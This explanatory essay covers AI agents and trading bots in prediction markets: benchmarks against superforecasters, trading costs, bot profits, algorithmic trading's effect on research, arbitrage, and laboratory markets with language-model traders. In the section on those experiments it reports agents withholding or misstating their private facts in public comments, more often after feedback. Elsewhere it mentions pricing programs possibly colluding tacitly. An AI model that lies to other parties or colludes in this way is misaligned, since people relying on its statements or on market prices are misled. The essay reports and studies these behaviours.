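Sellers of forecasting systems make larger claims. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a startup founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him. Even if the claim is true, founders whose agents lost money are less likely to mention it, so customers can't use this result to predict their own.

### Where software has an advantage

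Some profitable programs make no forecast of their own. The Price Machine describes a wallet that turned roughly $315 into $437,600 in a month by trading very short-term cryptocurrency contracts. Polymarket's order book lagged briefly behind bitcoin's price on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and the program traded before it caught up, winning 98 percent of the time. Polymarket introduced a fee on these contracts in January 2026, and ChainCatcher reports that the win rate of one wallet using this strategy has since fallen to 54.7 percent. In sports markets, programs can react to a goal before people watching a stream with a 30-second delay see it.

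Other programs look for related contracts with inconsistent prices. Such trades earned traders about $40 million in a year on Polymarket, according to DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors*. Many programs also earn the spread as makers. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that 1 percent of maker addresses supply 84 percent of maker volume.

Language models can trade differently, by reading the rules for how each question will settle. On Manifold, the operator of an agent called CalibratedGhosts says it is doing well, although it needed many added rules and guardrails. In a written answer about its methods, the agent credited close reading of the settlement rules. For example, people might price a bill's passage at 12 percent because it sounds plausible, when the official record shows no movement in 15 months and the deadline is six days away. A model's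 account of its own success is weak evidence, but the strategy makes sense because software can easily check hundreds of small questions like this, which a person would find tedious.

### Better than people, but better than the price?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Manifold, Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters 75.6. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one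 who always answered 50 percent would score 50. The comparison uses little data from the superforecasters, who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Only 57 of the platform questions they answered have settled. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty.

Metaculus, a site where people forecast for points instead of trading, has fresher human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the top ten's results don't represent the typical bot. *Tetlock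 Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that entered the spring contest.

A trader has to beat the market price, which is harder than matching a superforecaster. ForecastBench gives entrants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting that price would score 70.93, and that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. Of 527 entries compared with the price on the due date, 442 were significantly less accurate. None was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

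Much of the measured skill may therefore come from the market itself, and an agent that mostly repeats the price adds little information by trading. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50 percent. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecasting US interest-rate decisions did only as well as the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in doubting AI ones, but the result agrees with Dominus's analysis.

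Decision markets also need conditional forecasts, which these tests don't cover. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasting among the abilities researchers still have to test. An agent might be good at predicting who will win an election but poor at predicting how the result would affect the stock market.

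### Why a good forecaster can lose money

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested trading directly by replaying four Kalshi events from January 2026: a bitcoin price, New York's high temperature and two football contests. Each agent started each event with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes. An agent using gpt-4.1-nano, a small and now old OpenAI model, lost $110.62 in total, while one that traded at random lost $5.13. A simple rule made $66.68, almost all of it on bitcoin, by buying when a price fell unusually far below its recent average and selling when it rose unusually far above it.

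The language model lost more in total than the random agent because it traded 25 times as many contracts, not because it chose worse trades. It lost about 5.3 cents per contract, while the random agent lost 6.2 cents. Its prompt had warned that fees were high and told it to trade only with a clear edge. Four events are too few to rank strategies, and a stronger model might do much better. The replay also leaves out how other traders would have reacted.

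Trading costs can turn a correct forecast into a loss. Suppose the highest bid for a contract is 48 cents, the lowest ask is 52, and an agent correctly estimates a 53 percent chance. The agent seems to have a 3-cent advantage over the 50-cent midpoint. But to trade immediately it must pay 52 cents plus a fee, which Arora and Malpani's benchmark sets at 7% × price × (1 − price), or about 1.75 cents. It therefore pays about 53.75 cents for a contract worth 53. The two-cent cost of crossing the spread is realistic for a mid-priced contract. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) puts this cost at roughly 2 to 4 percent of the price on Polymarket, and several times more for contracts below 10 cents.

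The agent could instead post its own offer to buy at 49 cents. It would avoid the spread and pay a quarter of the fee rate, but it would trade only if someone accepted the offer, and people are most eager to sell when they have just seen bad news. Large orders also cost more per contract, because they use up the cheapest sell offers first.

Bets that are too large can ruin a trader even without these costs. Suppose an agent makes a hundred even-money bets, each with a 60 percent chance of winning, and wins 60 of them. If it stakes a fifth of its money each time, $1,000 grows to about $7,500. If it stakes half, it ends with $33, because a win after a loss recovers only half of what it lost.

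Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego, found that forecasting skill and trading skill on Polymarket were almost unrelated (Quantpedia, *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*). Ordinary traders picked the winning side more often than bots did but lost money because they bought after the price had moved. For example, someone who pays 95 cents for contracts with a 94 percent chance of paying $1 is nearly always right but loses an average of one cent per contract.

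Language-model agents have also struggled in cryptocurrency trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows one fleet of 3,505 accounts that people funded with real money and another that traded mostly with simulated money. Neither fleet showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the second lost money. Cryptocurrency prices may be harder to forecast than elections, so this result is only weak evidence about how agents perform in prediction markets.

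### Do bots win?

Bots on Polymarket made money as a group, but most of them lost money. Silverman, Popper and Patino's *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* analyzed every wallet active between early 2025 and April 2026. It used Della Vedova's definition of a bot, a wallet that averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in total. Together, bots made $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the gains went to 823 accounts that each made over $100,000.

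Bitquery, using its round-the-clock test, found that bots lost about $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after. Its sample included only markets that opened and settled within nine days in August 2026, so all were short contracts, where bots compete mainly with other bots. Polymarket had charged no trading fees before January 2026. Della Vedova's definition of a bot also includes some people who trade heavily. The longer record is better evidence that a few automated traders have made a lot of money, while Bitquery's sample suggests that running a bot is no longer an easy way to do so.

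### Who supplies the information?

Profit doesn't show who makes prices accurate, since a market maker can earn the spread without knowing anything about the event. *Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, 2026), as described by The Jerusalem Post, covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. To try to separate skill from profit, it in effect compares each account's results with how the account would have done if a coin had chosen the side of every trade. By this test, 3.14 percent of accounts were skilled winners, according to TodayOnChain's *Skilled Polymarket traders are a 3% minority*. Their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. Only 12 percent of the top earners were in this group.

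MEXC reports that skilled traders and market makers together made up less than 3.5 percent of accounts but took more than 30 percent of the gains, while 67 percent of accounts bore all the losses. Price accuracy therefore seems to depend on a small group of informed traders.

Other studies agree that gains are concentrated, but are more cautious about skill. Akey, Grégoire, Harvie and Martineau examined 2.4 million Polymarket users and found that 68.8 percent had lost money since 2022, while the top 1 percent took 76.5 percent of the gains, according to TodayOnChain. Most of the profit went to makers. Bossaerts and co-authors found that accounts' monthly results persist modestly, but warned that this may reflect which accounts were in the sample. They also thought inside information was unlikely to explain the biggest winners' gains. Luck can look like skill when bets are related, because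 someone who backs one party in twenty races may in effect have made one bet. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) reports simulations in which tests that ignored such links had false discovery rates of 12.5 to 39.4 percent, compared with under 1 percent for tests that allowed for them.

None of this establishes whether software runs the skilled accounts, because a wallet's record shows what it traded but not who or what made the decision. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a rule that flags 1,950 accounts as possible insiders because they opened shortly before an event, bet mainly on it and then stopped. The rule would also flag a bot built for a single event and then switched off.

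A rough comparison suggests that fast bots are at most a minority of the skilled group. The 3.14 percent of accounts that Gómez-Cram and his co-authors classed as skilled amounts to about 54,000, over four times the number of machine-run wallets in Bitquery's count. But the two studies cover different periods, and Bitquery's test would miss a slow, careful language-model agent. The data on skilled accounts also end in 2025, before the best bots had caught up with the professionals on Metaculus, so they can't show whether AI forecasters have since joined the skilled group.

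## Did algorithmic trading make prices more informative?

Fast programs have traded shares for more than twenty years, so economists know much more about their effects than about those of AI agents in prediction markets. Algorithmic trading made share prices respond faster to news, but it seems to have reduced the research behind those prices.

Both can be true, because getting known information into prices quickly is different from rewarding people for finding unpublished information. The two can even conflict. *High frequency trading and price efficiency* explains Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 argument that if information is costly to gather, no one will gather it once prices already contain all of it. Prices therefore have to remain somewhat inaccurate for traders to profit from gathering information.

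### Faster quotes and narrower spreads

Trading algorithms are more active in stocks that are already easy to trade, so comparing stocks with many and few algorithms would reveal little about the algorithms' effect. A change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003 gave researchers a better test. Until then, the exchange's official market makers and their clerks had entered the best bid and offer by hand. New software posted them automatically whenever the order book changed, which gave trading algorithms much quicker feedback. The exchange switched six stocks to the new software in January, more than 200 over the next two months, and all the rest on May 27.

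In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2008; journal version 2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied 1,082 stocks, comparing those that had switched with those that had not yet switched. Electronic messages rose by about 50 percent in the most active stocks. Among the largest companies, half the quoted spread, which averaged 5.31 basis points (hundredths of a percent) between 2001 and 2005, narrowed by 0.50 basis points. The same measure based on actual trade prices narrowed by only 0.17. The smallest stocks showed no reliable effect, perhaps because most of them switched at the very end, when few stocks were left to compare them with.

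Market makers earned more per trade than before, although Hendershott and his co-authors had expected harder competition among them to narrow spreads. But market makers also lost much less to better-informed traders, because a program could withdraw an outdated offer before anyone took advantage of it. As a result, prices moved more often because someone changed a quote and less often because someone traded.

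Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, studied the trades of 26 high-frequency firms in 120 stocks on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. These firms accounted for about 42 percent of trading in large stocks and 18 percent in small ones. The researchers split each price movement into a lasting part, which they treated as information, and a temporary part, which they treated as error. Overall, the firms traded in the direction of the lasting changes and against the temporary ones.

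The effect per trade was tiny. In a large stock, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points, or about a tenth of a cent on a $50 share. The firms' trades also predicted prices only three or four seconds ahead. Brogaard and his co-authors note that if the information would have become public anyway, the benefit to society may be small or even negative, since slower investors lose money to the firms. Their data can't show how prices would have behaved without fast traders, but getting an accurate share price three seconds sooner doesn't help a company decide whether to build a factory.

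### Less research before earnings announcements

Earnings announcements offer a way to measure slower research. A company publishes its profits on a date known in advance, much as a prediction market settles on a known date. To profit, investors have to work out the result beforehand, for example by studying filings or talking to suppliers. The announcement usually still reveals a lot. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024) found in *Warp Speed Price Moves* that share prices almost always jump when earnings come out.

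Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, measured how much of the news had reached the price early. The measure, called the jump ratio, is

jump ratio = (return from 1 day before the announcement to 2 days after) / (return from 21 days before to 2 days after)

If a share gains 10 percent over the whole period and 4 points of that come around the announcement, the ratio is about 0.4. A higher ratio means research has contributed less. Across 54,879 combinations of stock and quarter, a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices before announcements by 9 to 13 percent.

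Algorithms might trade more in companies whose earnings are hard to predict. To address this, Weller used differences in algorithmic trading that come from a stock's earlier price. All these shares trade in one-cent steps. A cent is a smaller fraction of an expensive share's price, and algorithms trade more when that fraction is small. The method works only if companies with expensive shares don't differ in some other way that affects research, which is hard to guarantee.

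A randomized experiment supports the finding. In October 2016, US regulators raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for about 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies and left it unchanged for about 1,400 others. *Tick Size Tolls* (Lee and Watts, 2018) found that algorithmic trading fell by about 11 percent in the five-cent group. Visits to those companies' filings on the regulator's website rose in the days before earnings announcements. Their share prices also predicted the coming earnings better, and their jump ratios fell. After the announcements, prices absorbed the news no more slowly than before.

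The larger step also widened spreads by about 24 basis points and reduced trading volume by about 18 percent, so algorithms may not explain all of the change. The experiment covered only smaller companies. Still, the two studies reached the same conclusion using different methods, and the web traffic is fairly direct evidence that people did more research.

### How fast traders take part of a researcher's profit

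A researcher has to trade to profit from what she learns, and her orders reveal some of it. Suppose she can spend $600 to discover that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 70. She plans to buy 4,000 contracts in two equal batches, and every 1,000 contracts that anyone buys raise the price by two cents. She pays an average of 52 cents for the first batch and 56 for the second, so she gains $640 on the contracts, or $40 after paying for the research.

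Suppose a program detects her first batch and buys 2,000 contracts before her second. The program pays an average of 56 cents, for an expected profit of $280. Her second batch now costs an average of 60 cents, her trading profit falls to $560, and she loses $40 overall. The price ends at 62 cents instead of 58, which is closer to the truth. But if she expects this, she won't do the research, and the price will stay at 50.

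*Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) extends Kyle's model, in which an informed trader hides among noise traders, by adding programs that learn from past orders. If the programs can observe those orders precisely enough, the informed trader's best response is to add random purchases and sales to her own orders so that the programs learn less from her trades.

Field evidence suggests that fast traders behave this way. Yang and Zhu cite a study of Swedish shares in which some high-frequency firms first sold to large investors who were buying, then bought alongside them if the order took a long time. In Canada, large investors' trading costs fell after a regulator made electronic messages more expensive and high-frequency trading declined. Yang and Zhu roughly estimate that back-running in the US earns billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for the institutional investors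 whose orders reveal the information. These figures depend on a model with only two trading periods, so they are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

The effect on prices is less certain. The abstract of an early draft, Yang and Zhu (2016), said that back-running delays price discovery and reduces research, but the published article calls the model's predictions about market quality ambiguous. The theory explains how algorithms could discourage research, though the evidence that they did comes from Weller and from Lee and Watts.

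It also suggests a drawback to the narrower spreads in New York. Market makers lost less to better-informed traders. Some of those traders were probably researchers, and any reduction in market makers' losses to them reduced their earnings by the same amount.

### The speed race and the flash crash

Fast traders also compete over news that everyone receives at once. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 contracts at 52 cents when an announcement raises their value to 60. The market maker's program tries to cancel the offer while ten rivals try to buy. The exchange processes one message at a time, so if all eleven are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-eleven chance of cancelling in time, and otherwise loses $80. Market makers have to cover such losses by charging everyone a wider spread.

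Each firm can gain by being slightly faster, but once they have all paid for faster equipment, none has an advantage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe how microwave links cut the round trip between New York and Chicago to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5. They blame continuous trading and propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and fills them all at a single price. In the example above, the ten rivals would then have to outbid one another, pushing the price close to 60 cents, and the market maker would lose little even if the cancellation came too late.

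A drawback of batching is that no trade can reveal new information until the next auction. Aldridge recounts that when Taiwan's stock exchange moved from batches to continuous trading in 2020, price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies. However, individual investors in the smaller stocks lost more. A delay of a few seconds would matter little in a market used to inform a decision several weeks away. But batching would not stop back-running, which occurs in Yang and Zhu's model even though that model fills all orders in batches.

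In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. According to Aldridge, high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, but they made it worse as offers to trade disappeared. Brogaard and his co-authors had found that the 26 firms they studied traded slightly more on the most volatile days of 2008 and 2009, but those daily averages could not show what would happen in the worst few minutes.

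In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and his colleagues argue that batching would make such crashes less likely, partly because more orders would be waiting at each price and programmers would have less reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed. MetaDAO averages prices over three days, which gives its decisions some protection against a brief crash but does nothing to keep traders in the market.

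### Cheaper data and AI

Language models make research cheaper, which could offset some of the lost incentive. If the researcher in the example could get her answer for $50 instead of $600, she would make a profit even if a program followed her trades. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites Dugast and Foucault (2025), who show that abundant data makes prices more informative.

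Making prices more informative can cost more than it is worth. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025) presents a model in which traders spend too much on information as it becomes cheaper and trade too heavily on what they learn. A tax or subsidy based only on the price and each person's trading volume generally can't correct both problems.

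Sheng and co-authors (2026) found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more than other funds, after adjusting for risk. The funds that adopted AI may have already been better managed. Even if AI caused the difference, we can't tell from the returns alone whether the funds discovered something new or just read public documents faster than their rivals.

Cheaper research also does little to make prices more informative if trading is expensive. According to Galanis, algorithmic market makers struggled to learn competitive prices in experiments by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025). This resembles the New York finding that market makers earned more per trade after 2003, although learning programs may also keep prices high through tacit collusion.

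### What carries over to prediction markets

Trading costs have more room to fall in prediction markets than in large stocks. By Dubach's figures, spreads on mid-priced Polymarket contracts are more than 20 times as wide, relative to price, as those on heavily traded US shares. Better market-making programs could therefore help a lot. But most contracts trade far less than a large stock, and in New York the smallest stocks showed no reliable benefit from algorithmic trading.

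Back-running should be easier on Polymarket than on a stock exchange, because a program can follow a wallet with a good record on the public blockchain, which adds new trades about every two seconds. A skilled trader can respond by spreading orders across several wallets or adding misleading trades, as Yang and Zhu's model would predict. No published study seems to have examined whether copying has reduced traders' research on Polymarket.

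Any such reduction would probably matter, because few traders seem to supply the information. Galanis describes a 2024 study in which Bossaerts and co-authors found that real LMSR markets with informed traders made better forecasts than those without.

### Arbitrage and its limits

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and contracts on them cost 48, 29 and 20 cents. Buying one of each costs 97 cents and is certain to return a dollar, so a trader can earn three cents before fees without knowing anything about the candidates. This is arbitrage, and the purchases push the prices up until they add up to about a dollar.

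If the Yes prices add up to more than a dollar, the trader buys No on every candidate instead. When Yes trades at 57, 30 and 22 cents, the three No contracts cost 43, 70 and 78 cents, or $1.91 in total. Two of them will pay a dollar each, for a profit of nine cents. The main risk is that one price moves before the trader has bought all three contracts.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* estimates the yearly gains from such trades on Polymarket at about $40 million, a tiny fraction of the money traded there.

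Arbitrage keeps the prices of related contracts consistent. Without it, a contract on interest rates above 4.25 percent could cost more than one on rates above 4.00 percent, which would imply a negative probability for the range between them. Arbitrage also spreads the effect of news from one contract to others. If a scandal lowers one candidate's price in a three-way race, trading programs will quickly buy all three contracts, which raises the prices of the other two.

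The same trades can spread mistakes. Suppose the correct prices for three candidates are 48, 30 and 22 cents, and a supporter of the first pushes its price up to 57. The arbitrage program can't identify which price is wrong, so it bets against all three candidates. If its bets lower each price equally, the prices end at 54, 27 and 19 cents. The first price is now closer to the correct one, but the other two, which were correct, are each three cents too low.

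A little algebra shows how much accuracy improves overall. Suppose the prices of m contracts add up to 1 + k, and arbitrage moves each of them by k/m. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the errors in the prices add up to k, and

sum of squared errors after = sum of squared errors before − k²/m

Arbitrage of this kind therefore always reduces the total squared error, but the reduction depends only on how inconsistent the prices were, not on how wrong they were. In the fan's case, measured in cents, the total falls from 81 to 54. In the first example, arbitrage would move the prices from 48, 29 and 20 cents to 49, 30 and 21, which add up to 100. If the true chances were 30, 50 and 20 percent, the total squared error would fall only from 765 to 762, and the prices would still favor the first candidate even though the second was more likely to win.

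Arbitrage helps even less with the comparison at the center of a decision market. If traders expect welfare of 0.56 with a policy and 0.50 without it, those two forecasts don't have to add up to a fixed total. Adding markets on overall welfare and on whether the policy will pass would let arbitrage correct the average of the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The gap between the forecasts could still be wrong, and correcting it would take a trader who knows something about the policy.

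## Can AI agents pool their private information by trading?

An informed trader can improve a price by herself, but other traders should also be able to work out from her orders roughly what she knows, combine it with their own information and move the price further. Polymarket's records can't show how well AI agents do this, because nobody knows what information each agent started with. In a laboratory market, the researcher hands out the information and so knows what the price should be. Galanis, an economist at Durham University, ran more than 4,000 such markets with language-model traders in 2026.

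### Contracts that can hide what traders know

Traders can fail to pool their information even if they reason perfectly. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) describes a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins the US presidency. One trader, who lives in Iowa, knows whether the candidate will win that state's caucus. The other, an analyst in Washington, knows only whether the national result will match the Iowa result. Together they know whether the candidate will become president. But if the four combinations of Iowa and national results are equally likely, each trader sees a 50 percent chance of victory whatever they have learned. Neither has a reason to move the price from 50 cents, so neither learns anything from the other. Adding a second contract on the caucus solves the problem. The analyst can infer the caucus result from the price after the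 Iowan trades, and then knows how to trade the first contract.

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) identifies which contracts can get stuck like this and calls those that can't "separable". A contract is separable if, for any price and any beliefs that leave the contract's value in doubt, at least one trader might have information that makes its expected value differ from that price.

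For a yes-or-no contract, his test for separability assigns each trader a number for each thing the trader might learn, then adds the numbers that match what the traders learned. The contract is separable if some choice of numbers always gives a positive total when the answer is Yes and a negative total when it is No. Suppose a contract pays if at least two of three facts are true, and each of three traders knows whether a different one of the facts is true. This contract passes the test because counting +1 for a true fact and −1 for a false one gives a positive total when at least two facts are true and a negative total otherwise.

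The Iowa contract doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the analyst's number is a for a match and a′ for a mismatch, and the Iowan's is c for a caucus win and c′ for a loss. The candidate becomes president after a match and a win, or a mismatch and a loss, so a + c and a′ + c′ must both be positive. The other two sums, a + c′ and a′ + c, must both be negative. But both pairs have the same total, a + a′ + c + c′, which can't be both positive and negative.

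Ostrovsky proved that if a contract is separable, its price in a market like the LMSR converges to the value implied by the traders' combined information. This happens in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no trader could gain by changing strategy, whether traders plan ahead or consider only their current trade. In the proof, an outsider watches all the trading, and her beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still in doubt, some trader could expect to profit by moving the price, even very late in the market. A trader who never takes that profit could gain by changing strategy, so this can't be an equilibrium.

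The theorem assumes endless rounds of trading and fully rational traders who don't mind risk. For contracts that aren't separable, Ostrovsky showed only that pooling fails under some starting beliefs. In the Iowa example, honest traders would eventually work out the answer if the odds were slightly uneven. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) extends the theorem to traders who can buy more information, and shows that some contracts may fail to pool information even when it is cheap.

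### Three facts about Company X

Galanis used only separable contracts, so the theory predicts that rational traders would find the right price every time. The contract pays £1 if Company X's profits pass 1 million next quarter. The answer depends on three facts, A, B and C. Each is that sales in a different country pass 1 million, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being true. Three agents with £1,000 each take turns trading in a fixed order in an LMSR market with b = 100. They all know the rule that links the facts to the answer and which facts each of the others has learned about. The experiment has four versions.

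| Version | Contract pays if | Each agent knows | True facts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are true | one fact | A, B, C | Yes |
| Medium | all three are true | one fact | A, B | No |
| Hard | all three are true | one fact | A, B, C | Yes |
| Very hard | exactly two are true | two facts | A, B, C | No |

In the easy version, agent 1 knows that A is true. The contract pays if B or C is also true, which has a 75 percent chance, so agent 1 should buy until the price is 0.75. If A had been false, agent 1 would have moved the price to 0.25 instead, so agent 2 can infer from the price that A is true. Agent 2 also knows that B is true. Two true statements are enough for the contract to pay, so agent 2 should push the price to 1, regardless of what agent 3 knows.

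In the very hard version, agent 1 knows B and C, agent 2 knows A and C, and agent 3 knows A and B. Each agent sees two true facts and one unknown, and the contract pays only if the unknown fact is false. All three therefore start at 50 percent, and they can reach the answer only by a chain of reasoning:

1. Agent 1 sets the price at 0.50. If B and C had both been false, agent 1 would have known that the answer was No and set the price at 0. Everyone can infer that at least one of B and C is true.
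2. Agent 2 leaves the price at 0.50. If C had been false, agent 2 would have inferred from the first step that B was true. Since it also knows A, it would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. Everyone can infer that C is true.
3. Agent 3 already knows that A and B are true. With C, that makes three, so the answer is No, and agent 3 should push the price to 0.

Agent 3 has to draw the decisive conclusion from a trade that agent 2 didn't make.

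Galanis adapted this from the well-known "dirty faces" puzzle, which also has a version with hats. Three girls wear red hats, and each sees only the other two hats. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red. The first girl says she can't tell the color of her own hat, and so does the second. The third can then work out that hers is red, because if it were white, the second girl would have known from the first girl's answer that her own was red. The models Galanis used could describe this puzzle fairly accurately in a separate conversation, but he found no sign in their comments that any of them recognized it while trading.

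### How often the price was right

The first 1,772 markets ran in January 2026 with eight models, mostly small or older ones: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small models that anyone can download, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. Eight of the twelve teams had three copies of one model, and the other four were mixed. Every team played each version with different starting prices, numbers of rounds and instructions. The prompt showed agents how far various trades would move the price, so they didn't have to do the arithmetic.

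The median price of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard version and 0.50 in the very hard version. In the very hard version, each agent would set a price of 0.50 using only its own two facts, so the typical market did not pool the agents' information.

Many markets did much worse than the median. The next table shows how many ended within 0.1 of the correct price and how many were confidently wrong, ending more than 0.9 away from it. It also includes 576 markets that Galanis ran in April 2026 with three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

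| Version | Right, January | Confidently wrong, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 5.8% | 80.6% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 15.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 26.4% | 51.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 10.4% |

In the medium version, agent 3 knows that C is false, which is enough to determine the answer, and it always trades last. The perfect score therefore shows that agent 3 understood the contract, but not that it learned anything from the others.

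The hard version is a better test. Agent 1 should set the price at 0.25, agent 2 should raise it to 0.50, and agent 3 should infer from these prices that both of the others had good news. But some of the successes in this version were probably luck. The weakest teams drifted toward a price of about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard versions, although the correct price was 1 in the hard version and 0 in the very hard one. Because Galanis used only one set of facts for each version, a team that tended to buy Yes could appear skilled in the hard version.

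Some agents also reasoned correctly and then traded badly. In an easy market, one agent correctly calculated a 75 percent chance when the price was 0.50. In its private notes, it then recommended buying about 534 contracts, which would push the price to 0.995, a level it described as "still below my true belief." Buying 110 contracts would have moved the price to 0.75, with an expected profit of about £13. Buying 534 has an expected loss of about £65 and makes the price useless to the next agent, since no single fact could justify a price that high.

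The agents lost an average of £46 each. If they had all reasoned correctly, the operator's subsidy would have given them an average profit of £25. The price moved toward the truth in the typical market, so the average loss must come from a minority of markets with large losses. Agents who traded first lost about £58 on average, those who traded second lost about £100, and those who traded third made about £20.

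### Chat, instructions and feedback

In half of the markets, agents could post public comments. If they had all stated their facts, any of them could have worked out the answer. But comments made no measurable difference to accuracy. The average log error was 5.2, and the experiment was large enough to detect an average change of about 0.8.

The likely reason is that agents often kept their facts to themselves. Withholding a fact can make sense for an agent that will trade again, because the others could use the fact before it does. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's fact, avoided it or misstated it. Withholding and lying were more common in the three harder versions than in the easy one. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, but this is weak evidence of secrecy, since people's working notes also tend to be longer than their announcements.

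The timing of honest comments suggests the agents weren't planning ahead. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, with one agent trading in each round. Agents became more honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to end, but they did so in round 6 even when they knew there would be nine rounds. Agents 1 and 2 were barely more honest, if at all, on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belonged to agent 3, so its place in the order may explain part of the pattern.

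Telling agents to maximize their profit over the whole market, instead of only in the current round, didn't measurably change accuracy. Running the market for longer didn't either.

Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets with a summary of the first results in the prompt, including that trading third was the most profitable and that public comments didn't affect accuracy. Prices became no more accurate, and agents withheld or misstated their facts more often. This leaves open whether agents can learn from experience, because the summary didn't cover how to interpret other agents' trades or include the agents' own past mistakes.

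The starting price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) had no detectable effect on average, although the experiment was poorly suited to finding one. In the very hard version, the worst markets ended further from the truth when they started closer to it. Starting prices can also matter when people trade. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment, that separable contracts can fail to pool information if some traders are unsure of the odds and dislike that uncertainty, and that the starting price then affects how much the market pools.

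### What stronger models changed

In the January markets, teams with higher scores on a general index of AI ability made fewer disastrous errors, but their median market was no more accurate. An agent tended to earn more when its own score was higher and when its team's average score was lower.

The April models improved most where they needed to reason little about other agents. In the very hard version, they were right no more often than the January models, but they were confidently wrong much less often. Two-thirds of their markets ended within 0.1 of 0.50, up from 38 percent in January. Galanis concludes that the more capable models were undecided where the earlier ones had been confidently wrong, which helps the agents financially but doesn't help someone reading the price.

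There is a more charitable explanation. Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that every trader is rational and expects the others to be rational too. Suppose agent 3 thinks there is only a chance r that agent 2 would have noticed the answer and pushed the price to 1 if C had been false. When agent 2 leaves the price alone, the probability that C is false, and so that the contract pays, is

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

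This is 0 if r is 1, as the theory requires, 0.33 if r is 0.5, and 0.44 if r is 0.2. A price within 0.1 of 0.50 is therefore correct whenever r is below about a third. Given how badly the January teams did, a perfect reasoner might well have doubted its partners that much. We can't tell from the final prices whether agent 3 failed to follow the argument or followed it and distrusted agent 2. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could pair a language model with two programmed traders that never make mistakes and tell the model so.

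### People in the same position

Galanis's markets had no human traders, so the comparison with human ability is indirect. He cites Weber's 2001 experiments, in which people played the simplest dirty-faces game much as theory predicts but did considerably worse as the number of steps grew. In Kneeland's 2015 experiment, 93 percent of people acted rationally themselves, but only 44 percent reasoned to a third level about one another's rationality, and 22 percent to a fourth. The agents began to have difficulty at a similar depth.

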